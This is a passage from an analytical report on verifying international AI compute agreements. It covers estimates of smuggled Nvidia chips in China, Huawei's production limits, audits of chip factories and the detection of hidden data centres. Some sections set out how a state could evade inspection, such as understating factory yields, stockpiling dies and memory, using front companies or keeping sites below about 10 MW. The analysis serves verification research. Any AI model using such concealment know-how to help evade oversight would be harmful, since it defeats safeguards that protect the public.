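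Some buyers import chips themselves instead of going through sellers whom a reporter could find. Epoch assumes that such sellers handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips, with a range from 57 to 96 per cent, and raises its total to account for the rest. Its median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. If the true share were 57 per cent, the same sales would imply a total of about a million. A government buying for a hidden project would have little reason to use sellers who advertise, so this count is a particularly poor guide to state-directed diversion.

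### How far the estimates support each other

Epoch gets its final figure by averaging the results of the two counts, giving more weight to the one based on alleged diversions. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the 700,000 from the count based on sellers, because both counts occasionally produce very large totals that pull up the average. Averaging also narrows the interval, since an underestimate in one count often offsets an overestimate in the other. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than that of either count alone.

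That narrowing is justified only if the two counts tend to be wrong for different reasons. They do to some extent, because one relies mainly on exporters and prosecutors and the other on shopkeepers in China. But five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the evidence on sales. It is also unclear how many of the chips that the Financial Times found on the Chinese market in 2025 were Supermicro servers already covered by the US indictment. The published interval therefore probably understates the uncertainty somewhat.

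Two other estimates are lower but well within Epoch's range. For CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90 per cent interval from roughly 20,000 to 800,000. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, the analyst Aqib Zakaria used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran his own simulation for 2025. He estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents over the two years, with an interval from about 194,000 to 1.3 million.

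The estimates differ more on which chips crossed the border than on how many. Epoch compares its own estimate of 466,000 chips with a combined 378,000 from CNAS and ChinaTalk. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents because Epoch assumes that more of the chips were recent models. A B200 counts as about two and a half H100s, so a wrong guess about the mix of chips changes the H100-equivalent total considerably even when the number of chips is right.

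The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS result directly, Epoch uses the CNAS ranges for sellers and their sales, and both rely on the same Financial Times report and Supermicro indictment. A single case can also change the estimates substantially. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when he included the Supermicro news. Another prosecution of that size would presumably raise all the estimates again.

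### What trade records add

Customs statistics provide a check that does not depend on sellers, reporters or prosecutors. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion worth leaving for China. At $250,000 to $500,000 for a server with eight chips, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 50,000 to 100,000 chips. That is between a tenth and a fifth of the number in Epoch's smuggling model, and it covers only one transit country.

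Epoch describes this pattern as consistent with smuggling, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Two countries' records of the same trade rarely match exactly. The exporting country may list goods under their next stop, such as Hong Kong, while the importing country lists them under the place they came from. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and some of the servers may have contained no AI chips. Still, ordinary bookkeeping differences would not easily produce a sixfold gap. The gap could also understate smuggling, because smugglers sometimes declare servers as other goods, which might not appear under servers in either country's figures.

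Seizures account for very little of this trade. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport found 30 falsely declared servers in October 2026, after finding 72 in June. Officials link one network to seizures worth over $25 million, which is less than 1 per cent of the gap in the trade records. The seizures came after the two years Epoch examined, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

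A search of purchase documents finds even less. C4ADS found 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, named explicitly in Chinese procurement records between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. An inspector with only such documents would have missed nearly all the chips that the models estimate.

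Chinese customs officers had little reason to leave the Malaysian servers out of their statistics, because the ban on selling them was American. A government that was cheating on an agreement would have a strong reason to omit such imports, and it controls its own customs service. Inspectors could still look for unexplained exports in other countries' records, but they could not rely on the cheating government's import records for comparison.

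### China's total stock

Inspectors who received a Chinese declaration would want to compare it with an independent estimate of how many chips China has. ChinaTalk tried to produce one by adding up every source of supply.

| Source | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
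| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most certain, since the foreign sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Its size depends heavily on the unit used. Chinese companies bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, far more than any other model, but these come to only about 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is much slower at arithmetic than the H100.

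In a companion article under the same title, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino worked from demand instead. He estimated that China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other services need 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. He also estimated that chips in service are busy about 55 per cent of the time, so these services require about 431,000. Adding 128,000 for training gives roughly 558,000. He then assumed that only 20 per cent of the chips China has bought are in service at any moment, because others are in transit, waiting for installation or held in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20 per cent gives 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

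The demand-side figure depends almost entirely on its last step, so the match between the two results is less impressive than it looks, even though the two authors compared them only after finishing. In that step, Corvino divides by the share of chips in use. He considers anything from 10 to 30 per cent plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. The two articles also measure slightly different things. Corvino's share refers to all the chips China has bought, whereas more than a third of Zakaria's total is foreign capacity that Chinese companies rent.

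Neither method could confirm a declaration closely enough to rule out a hidden project. Excluding rented capacity, ChinaTalk's supply-side figures put about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China. If the government declared 1.5 million, inspectors could not tell whether the missing 300,000 were in a secret data centre or had never existed, because the interval for smuggled chips alone is more than a million wide. The demand-side method is also weak because it starts from known or suspected uses. Corvino allows 45,000 H100-equivalents for surveillance, industrial systems and military-related work, and says he has the least confidence in this number.

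### Licensed chips and delivered chips

Recent US licences could have added more AI chips to China's total than smuggling did. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his authority under the Export Control Reform Act to release data on licence applications for Nvidia and AMD chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips and that the Commerce Department approved 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Tencent was to receive 150,000 of the chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged military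 links.

The H200 is as fast at arithmetic as the H100, and the MI325X is faster, so delivering all the approved chips would have added at least 879,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than Epoch's median for all smuggling up to the end of 2025 and nearly twice ChinaTalk's figure for all earlier legal purchases. Hardly any of the chips seem to have arrived. About ten companies had permission to buy the H200 by May 2026, but none had received one, and in July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Outlook India reports that Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that entries in the released records are labeled "Approved, not shipped".

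The Chinese government may be part of the reason, because it has discouraged companies from buying American chips. Anyone who treated the approvals as imports would overstate China's stock by several hundred thousand chips and wrongly suspect China of hiding them. Inspectors would need delivery records from the sellers, and preferably serial numbers, before counting licensed chips as part of that stock.

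### The world account

Chip makers' sales give a rough total for the whole world. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, uses Epoch's data to give a stock of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch had traced about 15.7 million of these to particular companies. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers as a group, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

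Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that much of the remainder probably belongs to smaller cloud companies and to national computing projects in countries such as Canada and France, so an owner missing from Epoch's list is not necessarily hiding anything. The remainder presumably includes the smuggled chips too. Epoch assumes that Nvidia did not mistakenly credit them to its largest customers, since most seem to have passed through server makers and small Asian cloud companies. If that is right, the median smuggling estimate would account for about a fifth of the 3.36 million.

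No one has traced the 15.7 million chips to their data centres either. Nvidia says that roughly half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers, and Epoch divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' spending on equipment. For 2025 it raised Amazon's share by one percentage point and lowered Google's by one, largely because of a single analyst estimate. One percentage point of Nvidia's 2025 sales is more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also records only who owns chips, not where they are or who uses them, and it leaves out chip makers' unsold inventory, which for Nvidia alone was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

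The total is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the figure of 20.2 million is already well out of date. If the percentage errors in the account stay the same, the number of chips they could conceal will grow as fast as the total.

Epoch estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. The American share of the world total would then be about 14.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's median smuggling estimate of 660,000 is a little over 3 per cent of the world's stock and about 4.5 per cent of the American share. If the United States hid 3 per cent of its chips, that would be about 436,000, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of the total smuggled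 into China in two years.

The threat model must therefore cover undeclared chips in both the United States and China. To hide 660,000 H100-equivalents, China would have to conceal roughly a third of the computing capacity on its territory. The United States could omit the same amount, perhaps by honest mistake, from a declaration that was more than 95 per cent complete. But any chips already smuggled into China would be missing from the sellers' records of lawful Chinese purchases, so a false Chinese declaration could match those records perfectly.

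Most methods for estimating smuggling would not help find withheld American chips. These chips would never cross a border, appear on a grey market or break an export law, so there would be no gap in customs data, no sellers for reporters to interview and no indictments. Chinese inspectors would have to start from the sales and ownership figures, in which a routine adjustment to one company's share can shift 100,000 H100-equivalents.

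## What production studies say about a state making its own chips

A state that makes AI chips at home leaves little trace in foreign sales records or customs data, so inspectors would have to estimate its output from its factories' capacity. Most studies of chip production concern Huawei and its Chinese suppliers, and they usually estimate how far these companies are behind Nvidia. An agreement would depend more on how many chips a government could make without declaring them, and even a country far behind Nvidia can make a dangerous number.

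### What a chip factory needs

A chip factory prints circuits onto silicon wafers 30 centimetres across, then cuts each wafer into pieces called dies. The machines for lithography, the printing step, are the hardest to obtain. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export controls keep EUV machines out of China. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints some layers in several passes, which is slower and costs more. According to Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about twice as many.

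Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70 per cent yield. At the same defect density, only 12 per cent of 800 mm² dies would work. This probably explains why Huawei moved to smaller dies. The Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm². At the defect density in Epoch's example, about 18 per cent of the larger dies and 35 per cent of the smaller ones would work. A wafer has room for roughly 80 of the larger dies or 140 of the smaller, enough for about seven working 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s.

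The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory. According to *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025), this memory consists of ordinary memory dies, a base die that routes signals in and out of the stack, and the packaging that binds them together. A packaging company then joins the memory to the processor. Epoch considers this step one of China's strengths because chip companies have outsourced packaging to Chinese firms for decades.

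### Estimating output from the scarcest part

Every chip needs a fixed set of parts, so the scarcest part limits how many chips a company can finish. For a chip like the 910C, the calculation is:

working chips = the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) × packaging yield

Huawei, for example, stockpiled foreign parts. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC. Epoch estimates that Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks before US controls on HBM took effect, and that 80 per cent went to Huawei. Each Ascend 910C chip needs 128 gigabytes of HBM, or eight 16-gigabyte stacks.

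| Part | Huawei's supply | Needed per 910C | Chips it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies from TSMC | 2.9 million | 2 | 1.45 million |
| HBM stacks | 10.4 million | 8 | 1.3 million |

Memory is scarcer than dies, so the stockpile is enough for only 1.3 million attempts at packaging a chip. At Epoch's assumed packaging yield of 80 per cent, about 1.04 million of these would produce working chips. Dies that SMIC made for Huawei would not raise this total, because there would be no memory to go with them. Huawei has already used most of the memory. Epoch subtracts the memory used in Huawei's production up to the end of 2025 and finds enough left for about 280,000 more 910Cs.

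The result is only as reliable as the stockpile estimates. An inspector would face the same difficulty, because a factory's output is hard to estimate from its capacity without knowing how many parts the company has in storage.

### Epoch's forecast for Huawei

Epoch extends this method to 2028 by assuming that HBM limits chip production throughout. It starts with estimates that the Chinese memory maker CXMT will devote 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It then applies yields, allows five months for a wafer to become a finished chip, and assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of the memory in 2026 and 65 per cent in 2028. A smaller producer, XMC, adds a tenth as much as CXMT.

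For 2026, Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100-equivalents it expects from Nvidia, and at most 6 per cent if Huawei's output is at the top of Epoch's range and Nvidia's is at the bottom. Only 240,000 of Huawei's chips would use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 would use a slower type of memory, and the rest would depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would be about half a per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and about 1 per cent in 2028.

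Memory explains less of the gap in 2028 than in 2026. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte of memory, so it produces nearly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11-fold, but the difference in computing per gigabyte grows to nine-fold, so Nvidia still produces about 100 times as much. Memory is still the larger factor in 2028, but Huawei is increasingly limited by the performance of its chips, which depends heavily on SMIC's older processes.

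Huawei intends to double the performance of its Ascend chips with each of the next two generations, and to ship systems this year that link 8,192 of them. It also plans to stack processor dies vertically, which it calls LogicFolding. It hopes that by 2031 two stacked layers made with older processes will match the transistor density of a far more advanced process. Epoch notes that the first Ascend chip with LogicFolding is due only in 2030, and that Nvidia is expected to stack denser dies in 2028. Epoch therefore expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

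These comparisons with Nvidia could mislead someone designing an agreement, because one per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028 is still about a million H100-equivalents. On the earlier assumptions, 32,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so a government would need to hide only about 3 per cent of that million. For 2030, Epoch sketches a deliberately optimistic case in which Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is about as much as the entire American stock in the earlier estimates, although Epoch warns that this calculation is much rougher than its others.

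Measuring Huawei's chips in H100-equivalents probably overstates their usefulness, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch reports that when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei engineers could not get a training run to finish, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. A hidden project that relied on Chinese chips might need considerably more of them than a count in H100-equivalents would imply, at least until the software improves.

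### What newer reports change

Chinese memory makers have plenty of wafers but cannot yet turn many of them into HBM. CXMT has three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and upcoming factories could take its total past 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of 500,000 by 2028, about 15 per cent of world capacity for ordinary memory.

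CXMT's HBM has been slower to arrive. In April 2026 ZDNet Korea's *중 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reported that the company was still ordering only enough materials for samples of HBM3, which it had planned to mass-produce by the middle of the year. By October it was preparing limited production of the newer HBM3E. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, put the yield at 20 to 30 per cent, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix.

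Tom's Hardware concluded in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. Epoch's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 therefore looks rather high. If Huawei made none of these chips, its output for the year would be lower by about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

Outsiders also disagree about which memory Huawei's chips use. Tom's Hardware describes the memory in one version of the Ascend 950 as HBM. Huawei says it designed this memory itself but doesn't name the manufacturer. Epoch infers from a picture of the chip that the memory is an ordinary, slower type. If the chip does contain HBM, somebody is making or supplying large quantities of it that Epoch's model leaves out.

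SMIC's processor capacity seems less of a constraint than memory. In 2025, SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced capacity to reach nearly 50,000 wafers a month, with Ascend dies using a fairly small share. Huawei is also building its own factories. The Decoder, summarising SemiAnalysis, reported that these could rival SMIC's capacity in 2026, but no public count has confirmed that they did.

China's lithography industry is further behind. A Chinese DUV machine, the SSA/800-10W, had no confirmed use in production as of spring 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Epoch doubts that Chinese companies will produce advanced lithography machines before 2030. The government is pushing them to try, and new or expanding factories must reportedly buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers, according to The Tech Portal's *TSMC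 secures annual US licence to import chipmaking equipment for China operations* (2026).

### How Huawei obtained dies from TSMC

A government whose own factories fall short can try to get a foreign factory to make its designs. US controls forbid Huawei from doing this, but in late 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors and found a die made by TSMC. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, citing Reuters, reports that the die matched one that the Chinese chip designer Sophgo had ordered. TSMC told the US and Taiwanese authorities and stopped supplying Sophgo.

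Nobody has published a confirmed count of the dies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies and that Huawei had all of them. SemiAnalysis puts the number at more than 2.9 million. CSIS estimated that 2 million dies would be enough for a million 910Cs (WorldECR, 2025).

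A million 910Cs would equal about 800,000 H100-equivalents on paper. The Council on Foreign Relations cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C performs about 60 per cent as well as an H100, which would reduce the total to 600,000. Either figure is close to Epoch's median of 660,000 for all the finished chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. One deception at one factory may therefore have obtained the main component for about as much computing power as several years of smuggling. Huawei still needed memory for the dies, which it mostly got by buying HBM while that was legal.

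The deception succeeded because TSMC had no reliable way of knowing who would use the dies. Chip factories routinely make products they never see in use, and TSMC's checks depended heavily on what its customer told it. The deception was discovered only after the dies were inside finished processors. The Dutch site Tweakers relayed a Reuters report that the US government might fine TSMC a billion dollars or more, which would give factories a strong reason to check their customers more carefully.

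Until a new US rule ended the practice in November 2026, TSMC could make some advanced chips for Chinese designers after checking that the designs were below the control limits. According to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), factories must now presume that a processor is controlled if it is made on a 16-nanometre or newer process and has more than a certain number of transistors. Designers with a Chinese parent company can no longer rebut this presumption unless the US government has approved them, and no mainland Chinese firms are on the approved list.

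TSMC has halted the affected orders unless customers obtain US licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). TSMC staff must now examine customers' owners, packaging companies and shipping routes, including for orders through intermediaries in Europe, Japan or the United States. This makes it harder to repeat the Sophgo purchase. But the rule still depends on who owns the designer, so a front company that hid its Chinese owner well enough could try to rebut the presumption as a foreign customer.

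### The MATCH Act and chipmaking equipment

The US Congress is trying to slow Chinese production by restricting the machines that China imports. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in April 2026, would ban exports of the main DUV machines to all of China. It would also require the US government to refuse, by default, licences to supply the factories of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei. Allies such as the Netherlands and Japan would get 150 days to adopt equivalent rules before the United States applied its own to their companies.

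The bill was close to passing in early December. Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard that the last congressional leader whose approval it needed had agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says that US toolmakers may not service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still do. An earlier draft of the act would have stopped the two foreign companies, but the latest version, softened in negotiations, would let them continue with US permission. Even so, Germany, France and three other countries backed Dutch objections to the bill at a meeting of trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

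Supporters want the bill to cover whole companies because firms can move equipment. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports lawmakers' concern that Chinese firms buy machines for older factories and later use them in advanced ones. WorldECR reports that, according to CSIS's sources, Huawei has already moved American equipment between Chinese companies.

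Tighter equipment controls have mixed effects on a later agreement. They slow the growth of Chinese production, so a given percentage error in estimating it could hide fewer chips. But they also give China more reason to build its own machines, which would not appear in foreign suppliers' records. ASML engineers who maintain machines in China also know where those machines are, and inspectors could lose a useful source if the United States refused to let the engineers visit. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls "can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts".

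### Undeclared output and secret factories

A government that wants undeclared chips could understate what its known factories make, or build a factory that other countries don't know about. Understating output looks much easier. A hidden project with 32,000 H100-equivalents would need about 64,000 Ascend 950s. At the yields assumed above, the processor dies would take about 3,200 wafers, or roughly half a per cent of a year's output from SMIC's advanced lines at their expected 2025 capacity. The memory would be much harder to hide, because 64,000 chips is more than a quarter of all those Epoch expects Huawei to build with Chinese HBM in 2026, though that share would be far smaller by 2028.

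A secret factory would have to produce the same few thousand wafers with its own machines. Counting new chips at the factory gate works only if inspectors know about every advanced factory, which seems a reasonable assumption for now. The lithography machines come from ASML and Nikon, whose sales records would show how many went to China. The machines need spare parts and maintenance, and Chinese factories still buy some chemicals and materials that only one foreign supplier makes, according to SemiAnalysis.

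Experience is also hard to acquire in secret. Engineers raise yields by running large numbers of wafers and correcting what goes wrong, which a small hidden line could do only slowly. Even a small line built openly can take years. XMC has been building an HBM line since early 2024 to process 3,000 wafers a month, and by November 2026 Tom's Hardware could find no confirmation that the line had produced anything.

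The case against a secret factory would weaken if older processes were good enough. An agreement might forbid training runs that a few tens of thousands of slow chips could finish in several months. China already has the DUV machines to make such chips, and it could move some of those machines from a declared factory to a hidden one. A government could even use processes older than SMIC's best, but it would then need more chips and more electricity, which would make the data centre harder to hide.

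Chinese-made machines would weaken verification further, because inspectors could no longer compare foreign sales with the machines they found. China has reportedly made a covert effort to copy EUV technology. A Tom's Hardware article from January 2026, reposted on SoylentNews, says the resulting machine had not yet produced a chip. This is thin, second-hand evidence. If it is accurate, China tried to keep an important part of its chip programme secret, and outsiders learned of the effort before the machine worked.

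Stockpiled parts are probably the most serious problem in the near term, because a government with enough dies and memory needs only a packaging plant to make finished chips. Such a plant doesn't need the kind of lithography machines that SMIC depends on, and China has plenty of experienced packaging workers. A declaration that covered only finished chips would omit the parts. Epoch estimated that the HBM remaining at the start of 2026 was enough for about 220,000 H100-equivalents, and a government expecting an agreement could set aside a similar stock beforehand.

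Chinese inspectors would have less reason to fear a secret American factory, because the United States already has far more chips it could withhold and gets most new ones from TSMC in Taiwan. They would want access to TSMC's records and to those of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which would cover nearly all the memory for new American chips.

### What inspectors would count at a factory

Monitoring a factory would work much like an audit of materials. Inspectors would record the wafers that enter and then account for every die:

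wafers × dies per wafer = dies shipped + dies rejected + dies still in the factory

Inspectors would need similar accounts for HBM stacks and for the packaging plant, where the parts become chips with serial numbers and each chip's chain of custody would start. They would also have to count the parts already in storage on the day monitoring began, since they could not detect an error in that count from later accounts.

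Rejected parts are the easiest place to hide production. If a factory processes 10,000 wafers a month with 140 dies on each, and its managers report a yield five percentage points below the true one, they could write off 70,000 working dies a month as scrap. With two dies per chip and a packaging yield of 80 per cent, that is enough for 28,000 Ascend 950s, or 14,000 H100-equivalents. In less than three months, the factory could hide enough dies to make the chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

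HBM leaves even more room for this because CXMT's yields are so low. If the factory's true yield were 30 per cent and it reported 20, a third of its good stacks would be missing from the records. Inspectors could not easily call the lower figure implausible, since both are within the range that Reuters' sources gave. They would have to test a random sample of the rejects themselves and watch the rest being destroyed. They would also need rules for reworked parts and for dies with a fault in one section that could still run at reduced speed.

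Monitoring also needs to cover research and test production. YMTC, the other large Chinese memory maker, runs about 5,000 wafers a month of a product that Tom's Hardware describes as still in research and testing, with no plan to mass-produce it in that factory. A processor line of that size could make the dies for the 32,000 H100-equivalents in about three weeks.

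## What imagery, power and facility data say about hidden data centres

Chips missing from a factory's accounts or a seller's records still need a building, power and cooling to run, so inspectors who cannot account for every chip could look for the building. This search is fairly promising for very large sites, but a project much smaller than today's largest data centres can still break an agreement.

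### What a data centre reveals

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a big one needs a lot of cooling equipment, most of it outdoors. On a good satellite image, cooling towers appear as rows of blocks with large round fans on top. Analysts also look for a wide, flat-roofed hall with a substation and lines of backup generators beside it. The electricity company sees a high load that hardly changes between day and night. Scher and Thiergart point out that a working data centre may also stay within a narrow temperature range all day, which infrared images can help detect.

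Construction is easier to follow than operation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares a builder's announcements about a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with satellite images of the site. The company said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations. Images taken before the roof is built can also show how the racks will be arranged.

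A second case in the FAS study is Colossus, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI. The company had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from a plane in April 2025 showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after the public complained. Outsiders caught this discrepancy, but they knew where the site was and could legally fly over it, whereas a government could close the airspace over a hidden project.

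Suppliers and staff also know about a data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' records, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. They also propose checking a declared data centre's design, as in nuclear inspections, to make sure it has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

None of the outside signs shows what the chips are or what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images could be used to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and think it might be hard to distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. So a state might not need a secret building if it could put undeclared chips in a data centre that everybody believes is running ordinary business software. Even for a known site, estimates of power capacity are rough. Epoch AI's method of counting cooling units put Colossus at 200 to 500 MW, while the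 published figure was 300 MW.

Many of these methods also need the suspected country's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that require little or no access to the country from those that require its approval. Satellites are in the first group. Flights, electricity records and design checks mostly depend on the country's government.

### How the signs weaken with size

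Koopmanschap and Barten published the most systematic public analysis of how size affects detection in July 2026. They divide enforcement into three problems: preventing escape (stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules), preventing uncontrolled acquisition (bringing new chips under monitoring) and detecting hidden capacity (finding chips that nobody declared). They ask whether each can still be solved as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. The table gives their findings on hidden sites, using their rule of thumb that one H100-equivalent needs about a kilowatt.

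| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What an observer could notice | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large load and heavy cooling equipment | Difficult to conceal, but a hidden site cannot be ruled out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of about 2,000 m² | Mostly detectable, unless the owner conceals it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Much lower |
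| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | No distinctive outside sign |

The main difference between a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents and one with 1,000 is the cooling. Cooling towers are only economic above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings over 18,500 m² have one, compared with 3 per cent of smaller buildings, so a row of towers beside a 2,000 m² building would look odd. A 1 MW data centre can use air-cooled chillers, which are common on ordinary commercial buildings.

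Smaller data centres are also harder to identify by their electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could conceivably visit that many, although smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady 10 MW or more. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and millions of American businesses use about as much electricity as a 0.1 MW data centre. A state that generated its own power could also keep a data centre out of the electricity company's records.

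On the assumptions used earlier, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, and 1,000 could do it in nine or ten months. Sites small enough to be hard to find could therefore reach an agreement's limit if it were set at 10²⁵ FLOP. These sites also matter more over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, a project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need 10,000 after about two years and 1,000 after about four.

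Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection of hidden capacity will fail before the other two safeguards, which are monitoring known chips and controlling chip production. Inspectors know where monitored chips are and can cut their power as a last resort, and chip production could be halted at a handful of factories, but inspectors can't shut down a data centre they haven't found. If all new chips are tracked, inspectors need to search only for chips made before the agreement began.

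That last condition is hard to meet. If a factory hid part of its output by understating its yield, the search for buildings would never end. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not consider legal and political obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

A hidden cluster could also be larger than their upper limit of roughly a million chips, because that limit counts only chips that nobody can trace to an owner. It leaves out any that a government could hide with the help of a company it controls.

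### The evidence for the 10 MW boundary

The claim that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 MW rests on a single piece of open research. In 2025 Joshua Clymer released a classifier that sorts satellite images by whether they show a data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data centre above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four smaller ones, which were 1.2, 0.5, 3.2 and 0.5 MW.

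The largest site the program missed was 3.2 MW, and the sample evidently had no sites between that and 10 MW, so the detection limit could be anywhere in that range. Four sites are also too few to show that the program would always miss small data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the sample size or the false alarm rate, and both matter. If the sample contained 20 large sites, a program that normally misses one in seven would still find all 20 about 5% of the time. If inspectors screened a million buildings and the program wrongly flagged one in a thousand, they would have a thousand false alarms to investigate, about as many as there are real data centres above 10 MW. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred, they would have 10,000.

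FAS is more pessimistic about searching from scratch. It says analysts might fail to pick out even a hyperscale data centre (one of at least 50 to 100 MW) without already knowing its location, because the buildings can look too generic. It also describes automated detection as "primarily conceptual at present", but Clymer's program is evidence that automation can do better than that, at least on the images he used. Neither source tested detection on a building whose owner was trying to disguise it.

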